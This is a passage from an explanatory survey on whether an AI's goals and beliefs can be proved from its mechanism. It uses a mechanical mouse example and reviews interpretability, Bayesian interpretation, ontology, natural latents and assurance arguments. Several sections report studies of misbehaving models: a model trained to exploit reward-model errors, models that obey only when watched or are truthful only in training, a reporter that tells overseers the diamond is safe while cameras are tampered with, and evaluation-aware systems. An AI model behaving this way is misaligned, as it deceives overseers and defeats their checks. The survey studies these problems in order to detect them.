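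For example, suppose someone says that the mouse's network first works out whether the first decimal digit of the reading is odd or even, then checks that answer against the actual digit. The mouse turns towards the smell if the two match and away from it if they don't. In an ordinary run they always match, so this silly algorithm behaves exactly like the mouse. But if we run it on the reading 0.6 and swap in "odd" from a run on 0.3, the answer no longer matches the digit, and the algorithm predicts a left turn.

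We can make this prediction come true. We can work out the exact reading from the hidden values, so our translation can include "odd or even" as a variable. After the swap, we have to translate the combination "0.6, but odd" back into hidden values. That combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so we may assign it any hidden values that are not already in use. If we choose 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, y is −0.6 and the mouse turns left, as predicted. The same works for every other combination, so the algorithm passes every test, but only because we built it into the translation.

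Putnam had reached a similar conclusion about objects with inputs and outputs. To implement an automaton, such an object must at least match its input-output behaviour, but Putnam argued that any object that does this implements every automaton with the same behaviour.

In practice, the problem is even worse than the theorem suggests. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to answer "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so we can't learn what they compute from the perfect match. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was nearly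 perfect from the start.

### Which translations should count?

The strictest rule requires each variable to have its own units, as in the mouse. Some single neurons carry a clear meaning, but the rule would miss any concept spread over several neurons that also do other work.

A looser and more popular rule allows only linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the hidden values. One reason for this rule is that the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so the network could use such a variable directly. In the mango experiment, linear translations followed the network's real progress much more closely and came near a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. But there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. Even the linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that the translations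 had learned part of the task.

Another idea is to allow complicated translations but penalize their complexity. Nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues point out that an older debate about similar methods left the question unresolved. Compact proofs offer one possible way, since a proof that relied on our odd-or-even translation would take longer than running the mouse on every reading.

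Testing a translation on new cases also helps. The flexible translations mostly failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But they worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained networks, so testing on new cases excludes only some of the bad translations.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear translations but admit that they can't justify this formally, and they recommend deciding case by case. The choice of translations is a further premise, so the claim "this network implements that algorithm" is incomplete until someone states which ones they allowed. A good check on that choice is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights.

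### When is a state a belief?

Even if everyone agreed on the algorithm, they would still need to decide what makes one of its variables a belief. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a precise condition. An interpretation map assigns to each state of a machine a probability distribution over states of the outside world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the distribution for that state is the one Bayes' rule gives.

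The mouse's network stores nothing between runs, so suppose we add a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one when the smell is stronger on the right, and goes down by one when it is stronger on the left. The cheese stays on one side, but a draught makes each sniff wrong 20 per cent of the time. We can read a count of n as odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the cheese is on the right, so a count of 1 means 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the next smell is also stronger on the right, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The counter moves to 2, which also means 16 to 1 on our reading. The two match in this way for every count, so we can consistently interpret the count as a belief about where the cheese is.

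The condition rules out some interpretations. Suppose the mouse remembers only its last sniff, and we interpret the state "right" as an 80 per cent belief that the cheese is on the right. A second sniff from the right should raise this to 94 per cent, but the mouse's state stays the same, so the interpretation is inconsistent. It would be consistent if the cheese jumped to a random side before each sniff. If noise can take a machine with finitely many states from any state to any other, the machine has only trivial interpretations. Taken strictly, this might apply to a real chip, because stray errors can change any bit in its memory.

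### Adding a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended the idea to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the true state of its surroundings. It specifies how actions change that state, what the agent observes, and a reward for each action in each state. We can read a machine as solving such a problem if it has a consistent interpretation map and also satisfies

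ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

for every state m. Here ψ(m) is the belief that we assign to the state, π\* gives the best action for a belief, and ω(m) is what the machine actually does. Biehl and Virgo proved that the beliefs of such a machine change exactly as the standard solution to the problem requires, so its actions are the best ones by the standard of its own model.

Suppose our mouse turns right when it has a positive count and left when it has a negative one, and the reward is 1 for each turn towards the cheese. The mouse always turns to the side where the cheese is more likely to be, so it satisfies the equation. This gives us a proof that starts from how a machine works and ends with a belief about cheese and a goal of reaching it. This is the closest any existing theorem comes to what the second approach needs.

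But we could also assume that the same mouse's sniffs are wrong 80 per cent of the time and that the reward is for turning away from the cheese. A count of 1 then means a 20 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right. Bayes' rule still holds, and turning right is still the best action. So the mouse is either a cheese lover with an accurate idea of how smell works or a cheese hater with a backwards one. Armstrong and Mindermann's cheese hater had to choose badly, but this one is perfectly rational, and we know everything about its mechanism.

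We prefer the first interpretation because the smell is stronger on the side where the cheese is. This fact about the room is deliberately left out of the consistency conditions so that a machine can have mistaken beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor accept that a machine's workings can't determine which interpretation is correct, but leave open that its design or evolution might.

The theorem also requires exact Bayesian updating, which we should not expect from a large trained network. A later paper in the same programme, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states.

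### What a doorstop believes

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but their proof covered only some regulators. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proved a version for all regulators, in a setting without randomness. An earlier result, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), applied only to regulators that can observe everything about the system they control.

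In the new theorem, someone chooses which combined states of the machine and its surroundings count as good. The machine is a good regulator if there is a set of these good states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The machine's belief in a given state is the set of all states of the surroundings that occur with that state in this set, without probabilities. Beliefs defined this way always update consistently, and the machine always "believes" that its goal is met.

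This connects the two approaches, because closed-loop proofs produce such sets. One example is Julian and Kochenderfer's set of reachable aircraft encounters. Their model allows several possible next states, but Virgo and colleagues say the theorem would be easy to extend to such cases. The safety proof would then imply that we can interpret the controller as having beliefs about the encounter and the goal of avoiding a near-collision. But we supplied that goal when we chose what to count as good.

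The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. Under the theorem, its one unchanging belief is that the door is somewhere in the good set. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, in which beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a way to measure how far a system is from this trivial case. They also stress that the beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the system, although only some patterns of behaviour allow a given interpretation.

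### A log of thoughts

People who worry about an AI want something more concrete than an interpretation map. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", a running list of what a system believes, wants and considers likely. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move would win with probability 0.8, and then the goal of making that move.

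Finding concepts inside a network doesn't produce such a log. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe one has happened or want one to happen. A log has to give both the proposition and the system's attitude to it.

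To turn a network's numbers into a log, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers says that most such theories use one or both of two principles. Under the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that becomes active when there are cats represents cats. Under the second, a state's content depends on how the system uses it, so a unit represents cats if turning it up makes the system look for them. Chalmers thinks neither principle is a complete theory alone. The first works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the second often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has.

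The two principles can also give different answers about the same number. When the mouse's y is 0.5, it looks like a belief because it carries the information that the smell is stronger on the right, but it also looks like an intention because it makes the mouse turn right. Nothing in the twelve numbers distinguishes the two. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly think that mechanism-based accounts of goals have trouble drawing the necessary boundaries.

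Current methods are better at identifying beliefs than goals. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal values as input, to tell whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the values for a square from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece there. This is good evidence that the network represents the board, because it satisfies both principles.

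But a probe needs correctly labeled examples. Anyone can check the board for a black piece on e4, but there is no similar way to check what goal a network has. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this difficulty because, like crosscoders, they break a network's internal values down into features that nobody has to choose beforehand. In 2024 Anthropic used one with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made Claude talk about the bridge constantly. But just under half of the features seemed to have a clear meaning, and Claude itself had supplied the interpretations. Features also usually represent concepts, and the published work doesn't make clear whether any represent goals.

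Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text already has the form of a log. But it is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer, and it can leave out the goals that matter most.

### Looking for goals that people have planted

One way to get correct labels is to train known goals into models and test whether a method can find them. Xu and Rivera tried something close to this in 2024 with the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on a signal from every token and others on a signal from a single random token in each text, a rough counterpart to an agent that is rewarded only occasionally. A classifier given only internal values could tell the copies apart, even after further training on a different set of mathematics problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens between the two groups. The classifier therefore detected how the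 models were trained, which is at best an indirect sign of how they pursue goals.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. Investigators must distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that follows them only when it infers that someone is paying attention. They may use only inputs on which the two behave identically, so they have to examine the models' internals. A harder version has 100 models, an unknown number of which are deceptive. At the time, Wasil and colleagues knew of no result about models' internals that would meaningfully strengthen an argument that a model was safe.

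Marks and colleagues came closer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers, and such programs make mistakes. The researchers gave a language model documents about a number of these mistakes, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The language model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, not just specific habits.

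Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model output its aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the aim.

This is evidence that people can discover a goal they were not told about. It is less clear how much of the success came from looking inside the model, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The training documents described the reward model's mistakes in plain words, which probably made both the data and the internal features easier to recognise. A goal that arose on its own during ordinary training might not be described anywhere in the data.

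None of these experiments proves anything about a model's goals in the way that algebra proves something about the mouse, because the researchers tried only a sample of inputs, and they or another model decided what the features meant. A positive result can still be convincing, especially if changing the feature changes the behaviour as expected, but a negative result is harder to use. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a method that finds 90 per cent of planted goals, with no false alarms, finds nothing. If the method is equally good at finding goals that arise by themselves, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. If it finds only 30 per cent of those goals, the chance is still about 7 per cent. Nobody can measure how often the method finds such goals without another way to find out which models have them.

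## How could one show what an AI's concepts refer to?

Suppose researchers find a goal inside a network. They locate a variable, change its value, and see the system work towards whatever the new value encodes. So far they have shown only a goal about a number in the network. To call it a goal about cheese or people, they also have to establish its reference, which is the relation between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about.

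### The cheese and its smell

We can put the mechanical mouse in two rooms. In the first, a piece of cheese lies to the mouse's left. In the second, a cloth rubbed with cheese lies to its left, and the cheese is in a sealed jar to its right. The sensor reads −0.6 in both rooms, so y is −0.5 and the mouse turns left. It gets the cheese in the first room but runs to the cloth in the second.

The mouse succeeds in both rooms if its goal is to reach the source of the smell, but fails in the second if its goal is to reach the cheese. Only an experiment that moves the smell away from the cheese can distinguish the two goals. A proof about the network can't replace that experiment, because every number in the network depends only on x, which is the same in both rooms. A theorem about all readings from −1 to 1 therefore applies to both rooms in the same way. Swapping internal values between runs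 doesn't help either, because those values are the same in both rooms.

Better sensors would leave the same problem with other objects. A mouse with eyes could tell the cloth from the cheese, but perhaps not the cheese from a wax copy. Jilk makes a related point about a filter that checks an agent's actions against rules. The rules depend on what the agent's input and output symbols mean, so anyone who changes a sensor has to revise the rules, even if the agent's code stays the same.

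Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, so its brain state could mean "fly" or "small dark moving thing". One popular answer is that the state means "fly" because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. By that standard, if training rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese, its variable is about cheese and the trip to the cloth is a mistake. This answer doesn't help predict which way the mouse will run, though it may be a good theory of meaning.

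### The empty corner

Trained agents do make this kind of mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through computer-drawn mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through the maze, but it ran to the empty corner. In goal misgeneralisation, a system's skills carry over to a new situation, but it pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun is another case.

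In a third experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting keys it didn't need. More varied training helps, as it did with the coins in CoinRun.

A year later, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined one of these maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the upper right. They found eleven channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the values in those channels, they could partly control where the mouse went. The network also had more than one goal, and which one it pursued depended on the maze. This comes close to locating a goal, but what the channels track in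 the picture could be the cheese or a patch of its colour. In a related test, Langosco's team gave an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it generally went for the gem.

For current language models, doing the task and getting the reward usually go together, like the cheese and its smell. The essay *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, warns that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. The director thinks recent evidence has made this more likely. A model's goal is also harder to test than the mouse's, because the mouse doesn't know that someone has moved the smell, whereas current AI systems, according to the essay, are fully aware that people are evaluating them.

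### When the model changes

Reference can also fail when a system learns a new model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new ontology (the things and states that its model contains) may not include atoms, which would leave its goal undefined.

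Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called the general task "ontology identification", and their standard example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the AI's world model. If the AI later switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon. The AI then assigns no value to any likely future, so it acts on the tiny remaining chance that the world contains indivisible carbon atoms.

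De Blanc looks for a translation in both directions between the two models that lets each predict as accurately as possible what happens in the other. In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation the program found matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

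The mouse example shows another limitation. Suppose the mouse's old model contains one thing, "cheese", which is on the left or the right and gives off a smell. Its new model contains two things, food and a source of smell, which can be on different sides. The translation has to predict what the mouse smells, so it will match the old "cheese" with the new source of smell. The mouse will then run to the cloth, even if its makers meant "cheese" to refer to the food.

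One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, since these stay the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world. An input is only a proxy for such a change, and the agent may find a way to manipulate the input.

In 2020 John Wentworth argued that human values raise the same difficulty, which he called the pointers problem. People care about things they never observe directly, such as a friend's happiness. These are latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations. To give an AI such a value, someone has to work out which variables in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the one in the person's head. There may be no corresponding variable, for example if the person cares about the welfare of ghosts.

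### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from ARC (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), turned this into a problem about training. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions that lead to footage people like. The actions are often too complicated for people to follow, and some of the plans that look best might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

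To predict footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, the predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account. ARC wants a way to extract the information the predictor uses. The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope its answers still reflect that information in harder cases.

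ARC describes two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and converts it into an answer. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. If people answer 1,000 training questions correctly, both reporters match all 1,000 answers, so the training doesn't favour either. If people get ten wrong, the simulator still matches all 1,000 but the translator matches only 990, so the training favours the simulator. Later, when a plan leads to a theft that the footage doesn't show, the translator would report the theft and the simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

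Even with a proof that the reporter says "yes" whenever a certain internal variable is positive, someone would still have to show that the variable stands for the diamond and not for a person's belief about the diamond. More cameras would make deception harder, but ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, when the AI can fool all of them.

In 2021 ARC hoped for significant progress within a year. Early in 2022 it held a contest, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but found no solution. Two years later, Wasil and colleagues knew of no way to guarantee that powerful models report their beliefs accurately.

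Experiments on easier cases have given more encouraging results. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' internal activations could usually still recover the right answer. On a standard measure of how well a method separates true statements from false ones, the best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. But people knew the answers to the harder questions too, so they could check the probe, which they can't do in the vault example.

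ARC now hopes that its mechanistic explanations of networks will solve the problem. The camera normally shows a diamond because light from the diamond reaches it. If an explanation of the predictor captures this, people could use it to detect when the prediction "the camera will show a diamond" has a different cause. In *Returning to ARC*, the director gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. People who understood why its answers had been accurate could predict when they would become inaccurate. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The riskier of ARC's two main bets is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training, and the director gives that less than an even chance of being true.

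### Variables that two minds must share

ARC's direct translator can exist only if the human's variable is some function of the AI's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when that is certain. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

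- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either observable alone.

The theorem is that if Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, he can compute Alice's variable from his own. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ, must pass through Bob's variable.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ as his variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂.

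For example, let X₁ and X₂ each be a batch of 25 sniffs by the mouse, with each sniff independently wrong 20 per cent of the time. The side the smell comes from satisfies mediation exactly. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because the majority of 25 sniffs is wrong only about once in 2,700. The theorem allows for such small errors. So any agent that fully explains how the two batches are connected must have a variable from which you can almost always work out which side the smell comes from.

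That is useful because it rules out any mind, however strange its concepts, that predicts the sniffs perfectly but has no variable for the side of the smell. But the cheese may not be on the same side as the smell. To get a variable for the cheese, we would have to choose other observables, such as what the mouse sees and tastes. Similarly, if X₁ and X₂ are two stretches of footage from the vault, a perfect fake gives the same natural latent as the diamond. Choosing the observables is therefore a bridging assumption.

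The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions. An AI that predicts the world much better than people do would violate this assumption, at least for some observables. Finally, the theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. In the vault example, the theorem could show that a direct translator is possible, but training might still produce the human simulator.

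A related theorem concerns a weaker kind of natural latent, which each observable doesn't have to fully determine. Suppose the temperature in a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what it is. The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that in such cases there is always a coarser variable that each observable does nearly determine, such as whether it is warm enough for the mirror to fog. One step was wrong, and a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked in Lean, was not found until August 2026.

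The new proof at first allowed the coarser variable's total error to be up to 1,771 times the original error, and later work has reduced this factor to 96. Even with a factor of 96, an original error of 0.01 bits could grow to 0.96 bits, almost all the information in a variable whose only values are "left" and "right". The result is still too weak to support a practical claim about what a variable means.

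### Extracting a model from an agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, one can work out how its environment behaves from its choices, without looking inside the agent.

The live mouse on ice slips a quarter of the time when it tries to go right. You can find its probability of success by giving it a goal with two alternatives. It can start by turning left, and then it must try to go right 50 times and succeed at most k times. Or it can start by turning right, and then it must succeed more than k times out of 50. If k is 20, a good agent starts by turning right, since more than 20 successes are almost certain. If k is 45, it starts by turning left. The choice switches when k is about 37 or 38, which is about three quarters of 50, so the probability of success is about 0.75.

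In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ is the agent's failure rate, meaning the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is 0.75, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the truth. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

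The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its laws don't change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the agent always sees the true state, and that it doesn't choose at random. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed the last two assumptions, provided the failure rate is below a half.

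Oddly, this extension applies even to a mouse that is effectively blind because it gets the same input in every state. If the mouse is optimal for these goals, you can still extract the probabilities from its choices. There is no time limit, so it can move at random until it has made all the required attempts, and the only decision it has to get right is the first turn. Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals are about the real states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals were about observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

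That condition assumes what a theory of reference should establish. To extract a model of where the cheese is, you have to give the mouse goals about cheese, and it has to act on them as goals about cheese rather than smell. The extracted model also includes only the states that the researcher listed, so a model of the vault will leave out camera tampering if the researcher didn't list it.

Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem could help with safety, because the extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. That model could serve as the environment model that a proof about an agent's effects requires. But the theorem applies only if the agent pursues whatever goal people give it, which is in doubt if the AI might have goals of its own. Richens and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

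### Computations instead of cheese

In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, goals are about which computations the physical world is running. Kosoy starts with a hypothesis that covers both the state of the world and the outputs of all possible programs. The hypothesis is "infra-Bayesian" because it can be a set of probability distributions, which lets it leave some questions open. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs are running. Roughly, the world is running a program if changing the program's output would have changed the physical state.

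For a reading of 0.8, the mouse's program gives 0.5 and the mouse turns right. If the output had been −0.5, the mouse would have turned left, so that program is running in the room. A stone warming in the sun would have been the same with either output, so it isn't running the program, even if its states can be translated into the program's in the way Putnam proposed. The theory also avoids de Blanc's ontological crisis, because the list of possible programs stays the same when an agent replaces atoms with quantum fields in its model of the world. A goal about programs therefore remains well defined.

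This theory would give a proof a definition of what it means for a physical machine to run a particular computation. The hypothesis connecting physics with the outputs of programs would still be a bridging assumption, which people could support with evidence but not prove. In its general form, the theory covers every possible program, so nobody can carry out the full calculation for a real network.

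The theory also restricts what a goal can be. In Kosoy's original version, running an additional program can never make things worse, so an agent can't have the goal of preventing a computation, even one that amounts to someone's suffering. Goals must also be expressed in terms of programs. A goal about people might fit quite well if a mind is a computation, but cheese is not a program, so someone would have to translate a goal about cheese into programs and show that the translation still refers to cheese.

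## How would the steps be joined in one argument, and how much doubt would remain?

The claim that the mechanical mouse is trying to reach the cheese depends on theorems, measurements and definitions. Safety engineers can combine these in an assurance argument (or assurance case), which ties each claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement that something has a property, such as "the train is safe". Evidence is a record that bears directly on a claim, and an argument is a rule that leads from evidence and smaller claims to a larger one. A side claim is an extra condition that the rule needs, and a defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. Suppose the claim is that the mouse's sensor can tell left from right in a certain room.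 The evidence might be 300 test runs without an error, and the argument is that later runs will be like the tests. This argument needs the side claim that nobody rearranges the room, and an open window would be a defeater.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to make such cases more rigorous. They want the reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. All the doubt then lies in the premises, where people can examine it. They also want the people who write a case to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one, because anyone who expects a system to be safe tends to look for evidence that it is.

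### The argument for the mouse

Put the mouse in a closed room with one piece of cheese, more than 20 centimetres away and not directly behind it. The whole argument then looks like this:

| Step | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| For every reading x from −1 to 1, y has the same sign as x | Proved | Algebra |
| The chip's y has the same sign as the formula's | Proved for standard float32, assumed for this chip | A run on all 2 billion or so possible readings |
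| A positive y turns the mouse right and a negative y turns it left | Measured | Tests of the wiring and wheels |
| x is positive when the cheese is on the right and negative when it is on the left | Measured, then assumed for later runs | 300 test runs |
| **So the mouse turns towards the cheese** | Follows | |
| A point that always turns towards the cheese reaches it | Proved | The closed-loop theorem |
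| The mouse moves like that point | Measured, then assumed for later runs | The same 300 runs |
| **So the mouse reaches the cheese** | Follows | |
| A system that reliably reaches an outcome is trying to reach it if no other explanation predicts its behaviour as well | Assumed | A choice among disputed definitions |
| No other explanation predicts this mouse's behaviour as well | Assumed | Nobody has thought of one |
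| **So the mouse is trying to reach the cheese** | Follows | |

Only two of the eight premises are purely theorems. Wasil and colleagues divide the use of formal arguments into finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if true, and proving that statement. For the mouse, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, and nearly all the rest of the table connects the proved statement to cheese.

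### Adding up the doubt

Now give each source of doubt a number. The values here are only illustrations:

- The proofs contain a mistake: one in a billion.
- The chip, wiring or wheels fail: one in a million.
- The sensor or the room misbehaves: one in a hundred.
- The last two premises, which attribute the goal, are wrong: one in ten.

The conclusion loses its support if at least one of these things happens, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

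0.000000001 + 0.000001 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.110001001

So there is at most about an 11 per cent chance that the argument fails. The same limit applies to the chance that its conclusion is false, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Adding the chances of failure gives this limit whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that the argument fails is about 10.9 per cent.

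Attributing the goal accounts for about 91 per cent of the total doubt. Perfect proofs and perfect hardware would lower the bound on the total by about a millionth, while halving the doubt about the goal would lower the bound to 6 per cent. Someone who only wants to know whether the mouse reaches the cheese can leave out the goal, which lowers the bound to about 1 per cent.

Even when there is good reason to be confident in the reasoning and in each premise, confidence in the conclusion depends on how many premises there are. Ten premises that are each 95 per cent certain can leave as much as 50 per cent doubt. This qualifies the claim in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) that justified confidence in the reasoning and in every premise automatically gives confidence in the conclusion.

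Bloomfield and Rushby have a different reservation, that confidence can't be reduced to any single measurement. The mouse's total, for example, adds together figures that have different kinds of support. The "one in a hundred" for the sensor and the room has some basis, because if they really caused a failure that often, 300 runs without one would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. The "one in ten" for the goal is just somebody's judgement.

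### The cheese in the jar

When the cheese was sealed in its jar, the mouse ran to the cloth. This is a defeater for the premise that no other explanation predicts its behaviour as well. The premise was false even before that run, because "it wants the source of the smell" also fits every run in the original room. The people who estimated "one in ten" hadn't thought of that explanation.

They could rescue the argument without altering the algebra, either by changing the conclusion to "the mouse is trying to reach the source of the smell" or by defining a system's goal as whatever its training rewarded.

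Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the effect of hidden flaws on estimates of catastrophic risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A calculation only gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report's figure for this is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flaw. A proof that catastrophe is impossible makes P(X | A) zero but doesn't change the risk from a possible flaw in the argument.

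A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic for a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical papers, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. If the report puts the risk at one in a billion, correcting a flaw would almost always raise that estimate, because it has hardly any room to fall.

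Under the formula, the only ways to reduce a risk are to make the argument more reliable or to make its failure less dangerous. Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 as an example of a limit that regulators might set on the chance of AI systems escaping human control. An argument for safety with an 11 per cent chance of failing, like the mouse's, can meet that limit only if the chance of escape after a failure is below about 1 in 11,000.

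### What the proof contributes

Proving things about the network is useful because it leaves so little doubt, about a hundred-millionth of the total on these figures. If people tested the network on random readings instead, they would need about three billion tests without an error to show a rate below one in a billion with the same assurance that 300 runs give for a rate below one in a hundred. Float32 has fewer than three billion different readings between −1 and 1.

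Ord and colleagues consider an argument sound if its background theory is adequate, its model is adequate and its calculations are correct. They think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation, and they cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed. A machine-checked proof removes almost all doubt about the calculations, however many there are, but does not reduce doubt about the theory or the model.

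A proof matters more when somebody is looking for exceptions. If the network turned the wrong way for just one of its 2 billion readings, random tests would almost certainly miss the error, and it would hardly ever matter in ordinary use. But a person who wanted to misdirect the mouse could search for that reading and then produce it every time. The theorem guarantees that no such reading exists. The premise about the sensor has no such guarantee, because anyone with a fan can reverse the smell on every run, and 300 runs without a fan give no evidence about runs with one.

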